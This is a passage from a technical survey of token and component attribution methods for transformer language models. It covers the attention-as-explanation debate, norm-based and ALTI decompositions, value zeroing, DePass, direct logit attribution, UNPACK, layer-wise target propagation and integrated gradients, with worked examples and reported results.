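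These results may not carry over to the long documents and long answers that people usually want to trace. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. RIFT also can't distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that works against it, and its correlation with the signed changes was only 0.29 to 0.47. Its main advantage is speed. Once the model had run, RIFT typically scored every token in a SQuAD prompt in 1.3 milliseconds on one processor thread, whereas replacing every token in turn took several seconds on a graphics card. But it needs the attention weights of every layer, which the fastest implementations of attention don't return.

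### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before rollout appeared, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read text in both directions) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

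Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction barely changed. But when a model recognised diabetes in a patient's records, changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. Attention also agreed much better with gradients when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately. This suggests that much of the problem arose because the recurrent network had mixed information between words before they reached the attention layer, as the lower layers of a transformer do.

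Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer of text classifiers and rescaled the remaining weights. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the test cases for one type of model, neither removal changed the model's decision. They also removed items one at a time until the decision changed, which often took fewer removals when the items were ordered by gradient than when they were ordered by attention.

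In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so a trained model might never produce such weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They supported the reply with four tests:

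- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this made almost no difference to accuracy, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. On the diabetes data it varied a great deal for one of the two classes, which made the alternative weights there less surprising.
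- They gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word alone. It did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested. On most datasets, these weights were also poor guides for the simpler model.

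The third test shows that attention picks out informative words, but the original model's prediction may not depend on them. The fourth partly confirms Jain and Wallace's finding. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether the explanation must be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible to a reader. They advised caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

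*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the dispute mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers, which have one attention mechanism, while transformers have many. It also described a way to train models that put little attention on certain words but still rely on them, so low attention doesn't show that a model ignored a word.

Later tests on decoders have mostly been narrower, comparing how well different ways of combining attention weights predict the effects of changing the input. The results vary widely. AT2's learned weighting of heads works even where a plain average fails. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, RIFT predicted the measured effects fairly well, while flow, computed from the same graph of attention weights, was almost unrelated to them.

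Some of the remaining error comes from what attention weights leave out, including the value vectors. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a test that replaces what a method's top-ranked tokens pass to the target position with values from a reference run, then measures how far the probability of the correct token falls. HETA normally weights attention by the value vectors, and replacing this step with plain rollout made the results worse on all three of the test's measures.

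## How much each token writes into another token's vector

Decomposition methods use the vectors that heads copy as well as the attention weights. They split the vector at one position into one part for each position it drew on, then measure each part.

Within one layer, the split follows from the formula for a head. If the attention weights keep their observed values, we can group what the heads write at position $i$ by source position instead of by head:

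$$x_i + \sum_h o_i^{h} \;=\; \sum_{j \le i} T_i(j), \qquad T_i(j) \;=\; \sum_h a_{ij}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, \hat{x}_j \;+\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } j = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T_i(j)$ is the vector that position $j$ contributes to position $i$. $T_i(i)$ also includes position $i$'s old vector, which the residual stream carries forward. This decomposition only reorders the terms, so it is exact. Turning each vector into a number that measures how much it matters is the hard part.

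### Attention weight times vector length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures how much one token writes into another by the length (norm) of the copied vector, which equals the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector. The paper applies this measure to BERT-base, a 12-layer model in which every position reads the whole text, using 992 Wikipedia passages.

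Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads attend strongly to the token that separates two passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. The lengths of the transformed vectors explain why. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's transformed vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, although they received about as much attention.

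Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match words between the two languages. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The lengths therefore agree better than the attention weights with human judgements of which words correspond, but this agreement is weaker evidence about what the model relied on.

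### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

The copied vectors are only part of the new vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the old vector and the normalisation, which BERT applies after summing the two. With the divisor fixed at its observed value, normalisation treats every part alike, so the split remains exact apart from a constant that belongs to no token. They then measured how much of the result came from other positions:

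$$r_i \;=\; \frac{\lVert \text{sum of parts from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{sum of parts from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

| What the measure includes | Average share from other positions, BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of copied vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half assigned to the old vector | 48.6% | 47.9% |
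| Lengths, with the old vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the old vector and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A position's own vector accounted for about 81% of the total in BERT-base, far more than the half that attention rollout assumes. The vector already at the position is much longer than what the heads add to it, partly because the value and output matrices shrink vectors and partly because heads put large weights on short ones. The learned scale in BERT's normalisation reduces the heads' share further. The share from other positions was higher in small models (37% in BERT-tiny, against 15% in BERT-large) and at masked words, which BERT must predict from the surrounding text.

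Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) objected in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the old vector already contains information that earlier layers brought in from other positions. The 81% figure describes one layer, not how much of the original token survives. If we could multiply the shares, keeping 81% in each of 12 layers would leave about 8% that had stayed at its own position throughout.

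To attribute a vector to the original input tokens, a method has to combine its results across layers. GlobEnc, a 2022 method, computes a matrix of vector lengths for each layer and multiplies the matrices together, as in rollout. It also accounts for the normalisation after the MLP, but not for the MLP itself.

### When contributions cancel

Suppose three sources write to the same position. Source A writes (3, 0), B writes (−2.8, 0) and C writes (0, 1), so the sum is (0.2, 1). Measured by length, A and B contribute the most, but they almost cancel, and the sum is close to C's vector.

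Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a method called ALTI that compares each part with the output $y_i$ of the attention block:

$$c_{ij} \;=\; \frac{\max\!\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which is 1.2 for the output in the example. The distances from A, B and C to the output are 3.8, 4.0 and 0.2. A and B are further away than 1.2, so they get zero credit and C gets all of it.

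The formula compares each entry of a source's vector with the matching entry of the output. An entry counts in full if it has the same sign as the output's entry and is no larger. A larger entry counts for less, and one more than twice as large as the output's counts against the source, as does any entry with the opposite sign. A's first entry is 15 times as large as the output's, so A scores badly even though it points in the right direction.

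Whether C deserves all the credit depends on how later layers use the output. Removing A and B together would change the output only from (0.2, 1) to (0, 1), so the pair adds little, as ALTI indicates. But removing A alone would give (−2.8, 1), a change three times as large as removing C. When attention is frozen and no normalisation follows, the length of a part equals the size of the change from removing it. A later head might also read only the first entry, in which case it would receive 3 from A, −2.8 from B and nothing from C, the reverse of ALTI's ranking. Neither length nor ALTI shows that A and B oppose each other, since a length is never negative and ALTI sets negative scores to zero.

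Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for using distances. The vectors at different positions in these models tend to point in similar directions, so a part's direction matters as well as its length. A few entries are also far larger than the rest, and they have less influence on the Manhattan distance, which adds absolute differences, than on the usual length, which squares each entry.

They tested both choices by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For a BERT model classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 when scores used the length of each part, 0.300 when they used its Euclidean distance from the output, and 0.317 when they used Manhattan distance. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing each part with the output, and the rest came from switching to Manhattan distance.

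ALTI multiplies its layer matrices as rollout does, so in a decoder it should share some of rollout's bias towards early tokens. Its scores are also the same whichever answer is being explained, because it leaves out the final step that turns the vector into a prediction.

### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues avoided choosing a measure for the parts. Their method, value zeroing, works as follows:

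1. Run the layer normally and keep the vector it produces at position $i$.
2. Set the value vectors of token $j$ to zero in every head, leaving all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.
3. Run the rest of the layer again, including the MLP.
4. Score token $j$ by the cosine distance between the two vectors at position $i$, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

Zeroing one token's contribution measures its causal effect within one layer, with attention weights held fixed. The method reruns the MLP, so it needs no rule for dividing the MLP's output among sources. But the scores may not add up to the effect of zeroing several tokens together, and scoring every token in a prompt requires one extra run of each layer per token.

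If we treat A, B and C as other tokens and ignore everything after the sum, the three methods disagree:

| Source | Vector | Length | ALTI share | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| B | (−2.8, 0) | 2.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Value zeroing ranks A just above C. Removing A changes the output vector's direction sharply, while removing B makes the vector longer but changes its direction less.

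Mohebbi and colleagues used 4,276 sentences in which one cue word determines the right form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They masked the verb and checked how much of each method's score fell on the cue. Raw attention did worse than random scores, and value zeroing did best. BERT chose the right word 96% of the time, yet it seemed to make little use of the cue when measured by length-based scores that included the old vector and normalisation.

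They also replaced each word with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The table compares these results with Ferrando and colleagues' deletion test on a similar task, predicting whether a masked verb is singular or plural. All the methods, including value zeroing, combine layers by multiplying matrices, either by original design or because the researchers adapted them for the test.

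| Method, on BERT | Average fall in probability after deleting top tokens | Rank correlation with blanking, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.108 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths, with old vector and normalisation | 0.273 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | 0.251 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.372 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | not tested | 0.26 | 0.31 |

ALTI beats the length-based methods in both tests, which suggests that cancellation is a problem in trained models, but a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Rollout's correlation of 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small verb model evidently did not hold for BERT. The blanking test may favour value zeroing, since both measure the effect of removing something.

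The single-layer scores differed more. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's vectors to tell whether the masked word should be singular or plural. The classifier tended to do better on layers where value zeroing gave the cue more weight, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was −0.01 for ALTI without its matrix product. These figures are uncertain because they come from only a dozen layers. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extended vector-length scores and value zeroing to speech models.

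### Following the parts through the MLP

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each part to a number after every layer, which discards its direction. If B's contribution cancels A's only in a later layer, multiplying the numbers can't show it. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) describes DecompX, a 2023 method that carries the parts themselves from layer to layer and includes the MLP, so contributions can cancel before anyone measures them.

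Including the MLP requires choosing a rule for dividing each neuron's output among the sources. If two sources contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged, the neuron outputs 2. A proportional rule credits the sources with 3 and −1, while another rule could credit the first source with the whole output.

Raiyan and colleagues used GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts. They scored the words with a BERT model of 110 million parameters, dropped the lowest-scoring 20%, and gave the rest to Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on question answering fell from 81.3% to 79.8% with GlobEnc and to 74.7% with DecompX. On mathematical reasoning, it fell from 78.6% to 50.0% with GlobEnc and to 65.2% with DecompX. Including the MLP, as DecompX does, therefore didn't consistently help to choose words. This is only indirect evidence about the decompositions, because the scores describe which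 words mattered to BERT, not Llama.

### Decoder models

The formulas for vector lengths and ALTI were originally for models like BERT. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives versions for three families of decoders. Llama and Qwen normalise before attention, so the derivation divides each source by the size of its own vector and leaves the old vector at position $i$ undivided. Several heads in these models share one set of value weights, so the derivation copies those weights for each head. Gemma 2 normalises the attention output again before adding it, so its formula also divides by the size of that whole output.

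This derivation stops before the MLP. Liang and colleagues tested how similar the scores are across models, but not whether they predict the effects of changing the input. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 1,000 sentences had produced a given map of scores. When trained on maps from four other models and tested on Qwen2-1.5B, it was right 22.6% of the time with ALTI and 27.9% with rollout.

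Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, carried a full decomposition through decoders, including the MLP. Their method starts by crediting each embedding to its own token. It then passes every part through the layers with attention weights, divisors and neuron activations fixed at their observed values. If source $m$ supplies the amount $a_m$ to a neuron, it receives this share of the neuron's output:

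$$\alpha_m \;=\; \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

The parts always add up to the original vector, which Hong and colleagues count as a sign of faithfulness, but this would be true of any shares that add up to 1. The softmax rule can also give odd results. A source that supplies a negative value, such as −1, still gets a small positive share of the neuron's output. And if one source supplies 2 while a hundred others supply nothing, the first gets only about 7% and the others share the remaining 93%. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that the method is accurate. That has to be tested, and Hong and colleagues did compare softmax with other rules.

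In one test of DePass, researchers gave models questions along with false information. A classifier had learned to detect untruthful content in the models' internal vectors, and DePass traced its signal back to the prompt tokens responsible. The researchers masked those tokens and compared the result with TACS, which masks tokens whose own internal vectors look untruthful. Both methods masked the same number of tokens. For Llama 2 7B on the CounterFact dataset, accuracy was 57.5% without the false information and 10.2% with it. Masking raised it to 25.7% with TACS and 43.1% with DePass.

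DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, where the smaller one reached 51.9% with DePass and 60.1% with TACS. The overall advantage makes sense, because a position's vector may look untruthful only because of something it copied from an earlier token. The test checks whether DePass finds the right tokens, but not whether its shares are the right size.

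Hong and colleagues also masked the tokens that DePass ranked highest for the answer itself. In Llama 2 13B, this reduced the answer's probability more than masking the tokens ranked highest by gradient and attention methods. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally well, with those based on attention slightly ahead.

A full decomposition takes a lot of memory for long prompts because it stores a separate vector for every pair of position and source. Llama 3.1 8B has vectors of 4,096 entries, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 4 billion numbers at each layer, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 4 million numbers in an ordinary run. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so leaving out those pairs would roughly halve the total.

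Hong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because the parts can go through the model in parallel. The arithmetic still grows with the number of sources, since each part must pass through the layer's matrices. Splitting by token therefore requires roughly the same order of computation as removing each token in turn, although one pass yields the contributions to every position and layer. Dividing the prompt into 20 passages instead of 1,000 tokens would cut the storage fiftyfold.

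## Splitting an output score among heads and layers

Tracking each token's contribution through a model takes a lot of memory and computation. Dividing an output score among heads and MLP layers takes much less, because the residual stream is already a sum of these components' outputs.

### Direct logit attribution

If the divisor $s$ of the final normalisation keeps its observed value, the logit difference is a sum with one term for each component $c$:

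$$D(c) \;=\; \frac{u \cdot c}{s}$$

where $u$ is the answer direction, here "Lyon" minus "Oslo". Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Here is a small case with $s = 2$:

| Component | Write along the answer direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Head B | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A logit difference of 2 makes "Lyon" about 7.4 times as likely as "Oslo". Head B lowers this difference. Removing head A with $s$ held at 2 would lower it by 1.5. If removing head A also reduced $s$ to 1.6, the difference would fall from 2 to 1.0/1.6 = 0.625, a drop of about 1.4, even if no later component changed its output.

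Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so to explain one logit instead of a difference, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the average output vector of the whole vocabulary from the target token's. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100. When they divided the raw logit among the input tokens with AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, the scores passed their removal test on only 6% of examples. Subtracting the average raised this to 99%.

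Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the final normalisation and output vectors to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. This gives a provisional prediction for each layer. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, applied the technique to single attention heads in GPT-2. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the top token was "Yamato" for one head and "cities" for another. The probability of "Tokyo" was below 1% before these heads' attention block and 25% after it.

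The probabilities that the lens gives for a single component are easy to misread because, unlike logit contributions, they don't add up across components. Katz and Belinkov also used a prompt in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. GPT-2 small correctly names "Mary" as the recipient. The output of one attention block, decoded alone, ranked "John" first and gave "Mary" about 2%. Adding that output to the residual stream produced a vector that gave "Mary" almost 93%.

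*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens also fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. This may be partly because layers represent the same information in different directions. The sum in direct logit attribution is still exact in any model, but these differences affect what its terms mean. If an early component writes useful information in a direction that only a later layer turns into support for the answer, the later layer gets nearly all the credit.

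Direct logit attribution assigns exactly zero to anything written at an earlier position, so it credits an induction head but not the earlier head it depends on.

### Paths through several components

To recover indirect contributions, Elhage and colleagues write the model as a product of layers and multiply it out. For a model with two attention layers and no MLPs,

$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1)\,x^0 \;=\; x^0 + H_1 x^0 + H_2 x^0 + H_2 H_1 x^0$$

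where $x^0$ contains the embeddings, $I$ stands for the residual stream, and $H_\ell$ stands for everything the heads in layer $\ell$ copy when attention is frozen. Each term is a set of complete paths from the embeddings to the output. With 12 heads per layer, the last term contains 144 paths, one for each pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs virtual attention heads, because two copying steps in a row have the same form as one.

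The number of paths grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a path can use one head or none in each layer. That gives 13¹² paths (about 23 trillion) before counting MLPs, so nobody can inspect them all.

The expansion also treats attention weights as given, although earlier heads help determine them. One head can feed another in three ways. For example, suppose that in the Lyon prompt a late head at "is" copies from the position of "Lyon".

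- **Through its value.** An earlier head has added something to the position of "Lyon", such as the fact that it is a city, and the late head copies it.
- **Through its key.** An earlier head has marked the position of "Lyon" as belonging to Anna, which helps the late head find it.
- **Through its query.** An earlier head has brought "Anna" to the last position, so the late head looks for something that belongs to her.

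Elhage and colleagues measure how well two heads fit together from their weights alone. For the key, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtract the score expected of random matrices. In one two-layer model, the only substantial connections ran through keys, from a single first-layer head to the induction heads. (A software bug affected their original chart of these scores, and they later posted a corrected one.) These scores describe what one head could pass to another on any prompt, so explaining a particular prediction also requires the vectors from that run.

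### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace connections backwards through the model and discard weak ones, which avoids listing paths. They start at the final vector of the last position and use ALTI's measure of proximity to the sum to score each vector that went into it. They keep the connections that score above a threshold, such as 0.03, and repeat the procedure from the positions and layers those connections lead to. The remaining connections form a small graph of the stronger routes through the model.

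Ferrando and Voita tested this on the Mary and John task, where other researchers had already used patching to identify the responsible heads. The routes mostly contained those heads, along with several that appeared on almost every prompt but were not in the known circuit. These extra heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that uses patching.

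A second task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found almost the same heads active for 01 as for the original prompts, since the model still has to avoid 00. When the starting year ended in 00, the heads responsible for the comparison became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because it depends on the choice of contrast. Their own subtraction also depends on that choice, though they can compute the routes for a single prompt without a contrast.

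The method doesn't need a contrast, so it can be used on ordinary text. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, combined it with path patching and noted that the routes tend to include more generic components and form larger circuits. This is expected, because the scoring rule measures how much of the next vector a connection supplies, whether or not anything later uses it. As with ALTI, the scores don't depend on the answer, so the routes behind "Lyon" and "Oslo" would be identical.

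### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, keeps the sign of each contribution and follows queries and keys as well as values.

1. Give each component its direct contribution to the logit as credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read, in proportion to how much each one supplied along the answer direction. Divide an MLP's credit among its neurons in the same way. In later rounds, use the direction of the layer's actual output.
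3. Split each position's credit equally between the query, the key and the value. Within each branch, divide it among the earlier components that supplied the input. Divide a neuron's credit among the components that supplied its input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

Step 3 can produce very large shares when inputs nearly cancel. If two components supply 5 and −4.9, their shares of the total, 0.1, are 50 and −49, and each round could magnify the credit further. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example that minimum is 7.92, which gives shares of 0.63 and −0.62. These add up to about 0.01, so nearly all of the credit is lost at that step. Without the limit, UNPACK did no better than chance on a test of 15 prompts.

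UNPACK's treatment of keys can also give a component credit with the wrong sign. In the earlier two-token head, the opening marker contributed 0.18, but attention to it greatly reduced the head's support for "Lyon". UNPACK could still assign positive credit to a component that drew attention to the marker, because the marker's own contribution was positive.

Chen and colleagues compared their scores with three kinds of evidence. In the first test, they measured how strongly each component's output affected the attention scores and MLP inputs of later layers. They then subtracted that output from the input to all later attention layers, or all later MLP layers, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between effect strength and the drop in prediction quality, among components of the same layer,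 averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. They tested only about five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, which probably raised the correlations. The test also doesn't cover steps 2 to 4, because they computed the strengths before passing any credit back.

The second comparison does test the backward steps. In the Mary and John circuit, "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and other heads stop them from copying the repeated name by changing the name movers' queries. Path patching had established this connection and two others, one into the values of the suppressing heads and one into the keys of induction heads. Chen and colleagues started UNPACK from the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads that fed them. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of runs, with a median rank of 3 or better. UNPACK also found the right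 branch, ranking the suppressing heads first among inputs to the name movers' queries but tenth among inputs to their keys.

For the third test, they set the embeddings of input tokens to zero in order of their scores, on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. The average difference in probability between removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first was 0.085 for UNPACK and 0.084 for Information Flow Routes. Following queries, keys and signs therefore made almost no difference on this test, but it did help with the repeated name. The second "John" received much less credit for predicting "John" than the first did, and its credit was negative in three of the five Pythia models.

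### Components that always receive credit

The circuit rankings above left out the heads in the first layer (layer 0). When Chen and colleagues included them, the expected heads dropped from ranks 1–3 to ranks 1–7. Five layer-0 heads received about 53% of the credit going into the suppressing heads.

To test whether this credit was related to the task, they ran UNPACK on matched control prompts with three different names, so that no name repeated. One head in layer 3, which detects repeated tokens, supplied 4.4% of the credit to the suppressing heads on the original prompts and 0.2% on the controls. The share from a head in layer 0 rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. In layers 2 to 6, heads from the known circuit appeared among the inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls, while layer-0 heads appeared about equally often on both sets of prompts.

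Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 components to a bias term, a constant that the model adds whatever the prompt. These components may still do work that is needed for every prompt, such as preparing the embeddings for later layers, and a comparison with a control prompt would cancel that out. Part of their credit may also come from UNPACK's rule for keys, which credits a component even if it raises the attention score of every position equally. Such an increase leaves the attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

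A single run therefore doesn't show whether a component solves the task or is active on all text. Comparison with a control prompt can show this, if a suitable one exists. Chen and colleagues found no suitable control prompt for the task with years, although the year ending in 00 that Ferrando and Voita used seems to come close.

### Layer-wise target propagation

Tracing each component forward separately takes a run per component. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send the answer direction backward instead. For one head with frozen attention, the two approaches give the same number:

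$$u \cdot \left(a_{ij} W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_j\right) \;=\; \left(a_{ij} W_{OV}^{\top} u\right) \cdot \hat{x}_j$$

The bracket on the right is the answer direction as it applies at position $j$ before the head. It doesn't depend on which component writes to that position, so one backward pass gives a direction for every position and layer. Any component's contribution is then the dot product of its output with the direction at that position and layer, and includes both direct and indirect routes.

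Queries and keys need an approximation, and Jantsch and colleagues use the slope of the softmax. In the two-token head, the marker scores 0.2, "Lyon" scores 3.0 and the weighted average is 0.48. A small increase in the attention score of "Lyon" raises the head's output at a rate of 0.1 × (3.0 − 0.48), or 0.252. The same increase for the marker lowers the output at the same rate. A component that draws attention to the marker therefore gets negative credit, and one that raises both attention scores equally gets none. This avoids both problems with UNPACK's rule for keys, but a slope describes only small changes.

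In Llama-style MLPs, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. If these are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but tracing each number while holding the other fixed would assign 6 to each, for a total of 12. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this double counting by giving each path half the weight. For attention heads, they give half the weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths.

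They tested the method mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. In one test they set the highest-ranked tokens' embeddings to zero, and in another they set every other token's embedding to zero. The table gives the probability of the correct answer in the second test minus its probability in the first, averaged over different numbers of highest-ranked tokens, as a percentage of its probability with no embeddings set to zero.

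| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The advantage is largest for film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. For questions about a paragraph, plain average attention is almost as good. Information Flow Routes did worse than a random order on two of the three datasets, although it nearly matched UNPACK in Chen and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, and Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

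Jantsch and colleagues also ranked heads and neurons. On factual prompts, their method beat every alternative. On the Mary and John task, it scored 86.9, while ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. A direct comparison with patching is more informative. Across all 1,024 heads, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured causal effects, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, largely because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

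The method took 129 seconds on the paragraph questions, compared with about 90 minutes for either patching or DePass. It traces only the answer's own logit, so it misses components that help by lowering the logits of competing tokens. The contributions it assigns also don't add up exactly to the logit, because it approximates softmax.

Nothing in the model determines how credit should be divided between the value path and the query and key paths. When Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights, token scores were most accurate with 50–70% of the credit on the paths that carry content (the values and one of the two factors in each neuron), while component scores were most accurate with about 20% on those paths. Their even split is a compromise between the two.

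## Gradients and relevance passed backward through the model

Jantsch and colleagues' backward pass refines an older technique. Software for training neural networks can compute the gradient of any output score $f$, which is the rate at which the score changes as each number inside the model changes. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the method called gradient times input gives the token the score

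$$R_i \;=\; x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give scores for every token, head and neuron. In a linear model with no constant term, the scores add up to the output, and each one equals the leave-one-out effect. In a transformer, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around the actual input.

### Where the gradient vanishes

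Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and the output is 1.

Softmax has the same effect in an attention head. Suppose the two-token head from the Lyon example puts a weight of 0.99 on "Lyon" and 0.01 on the opening marker, and let $z$ be the difference between their attention scores, about 4.6. The weight on "Lyon" changes with $z$ at a rate of 0.99 × 0.01, so gradient times input gives $z$ a score of only 0.13. But setting $z$ to 0 would make the two weights equal and lower the head's output from 2.97 to 1.60, a drop of 1.37. As the weight on "Lyon" gets closer to 1, the method gives even less credit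 to the match between query and key. At a weight of 0.999, the score would be 0.02.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \;=\; (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With $z = 0$ as the baseline, the head's score difference gets the full 1.37. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

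The baseline determines what the scores mean, because they explain only the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text, and advise checking that the model's score there is close to zero. But the zero vector and the points between it and the input aren't words, so many of the gradients come from inputs unlike any in the training data. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left the method out of its comparison partly for this reason. The choice of baseline can change the results a great deal, and users have no way to choose one unless they already know the right answer.

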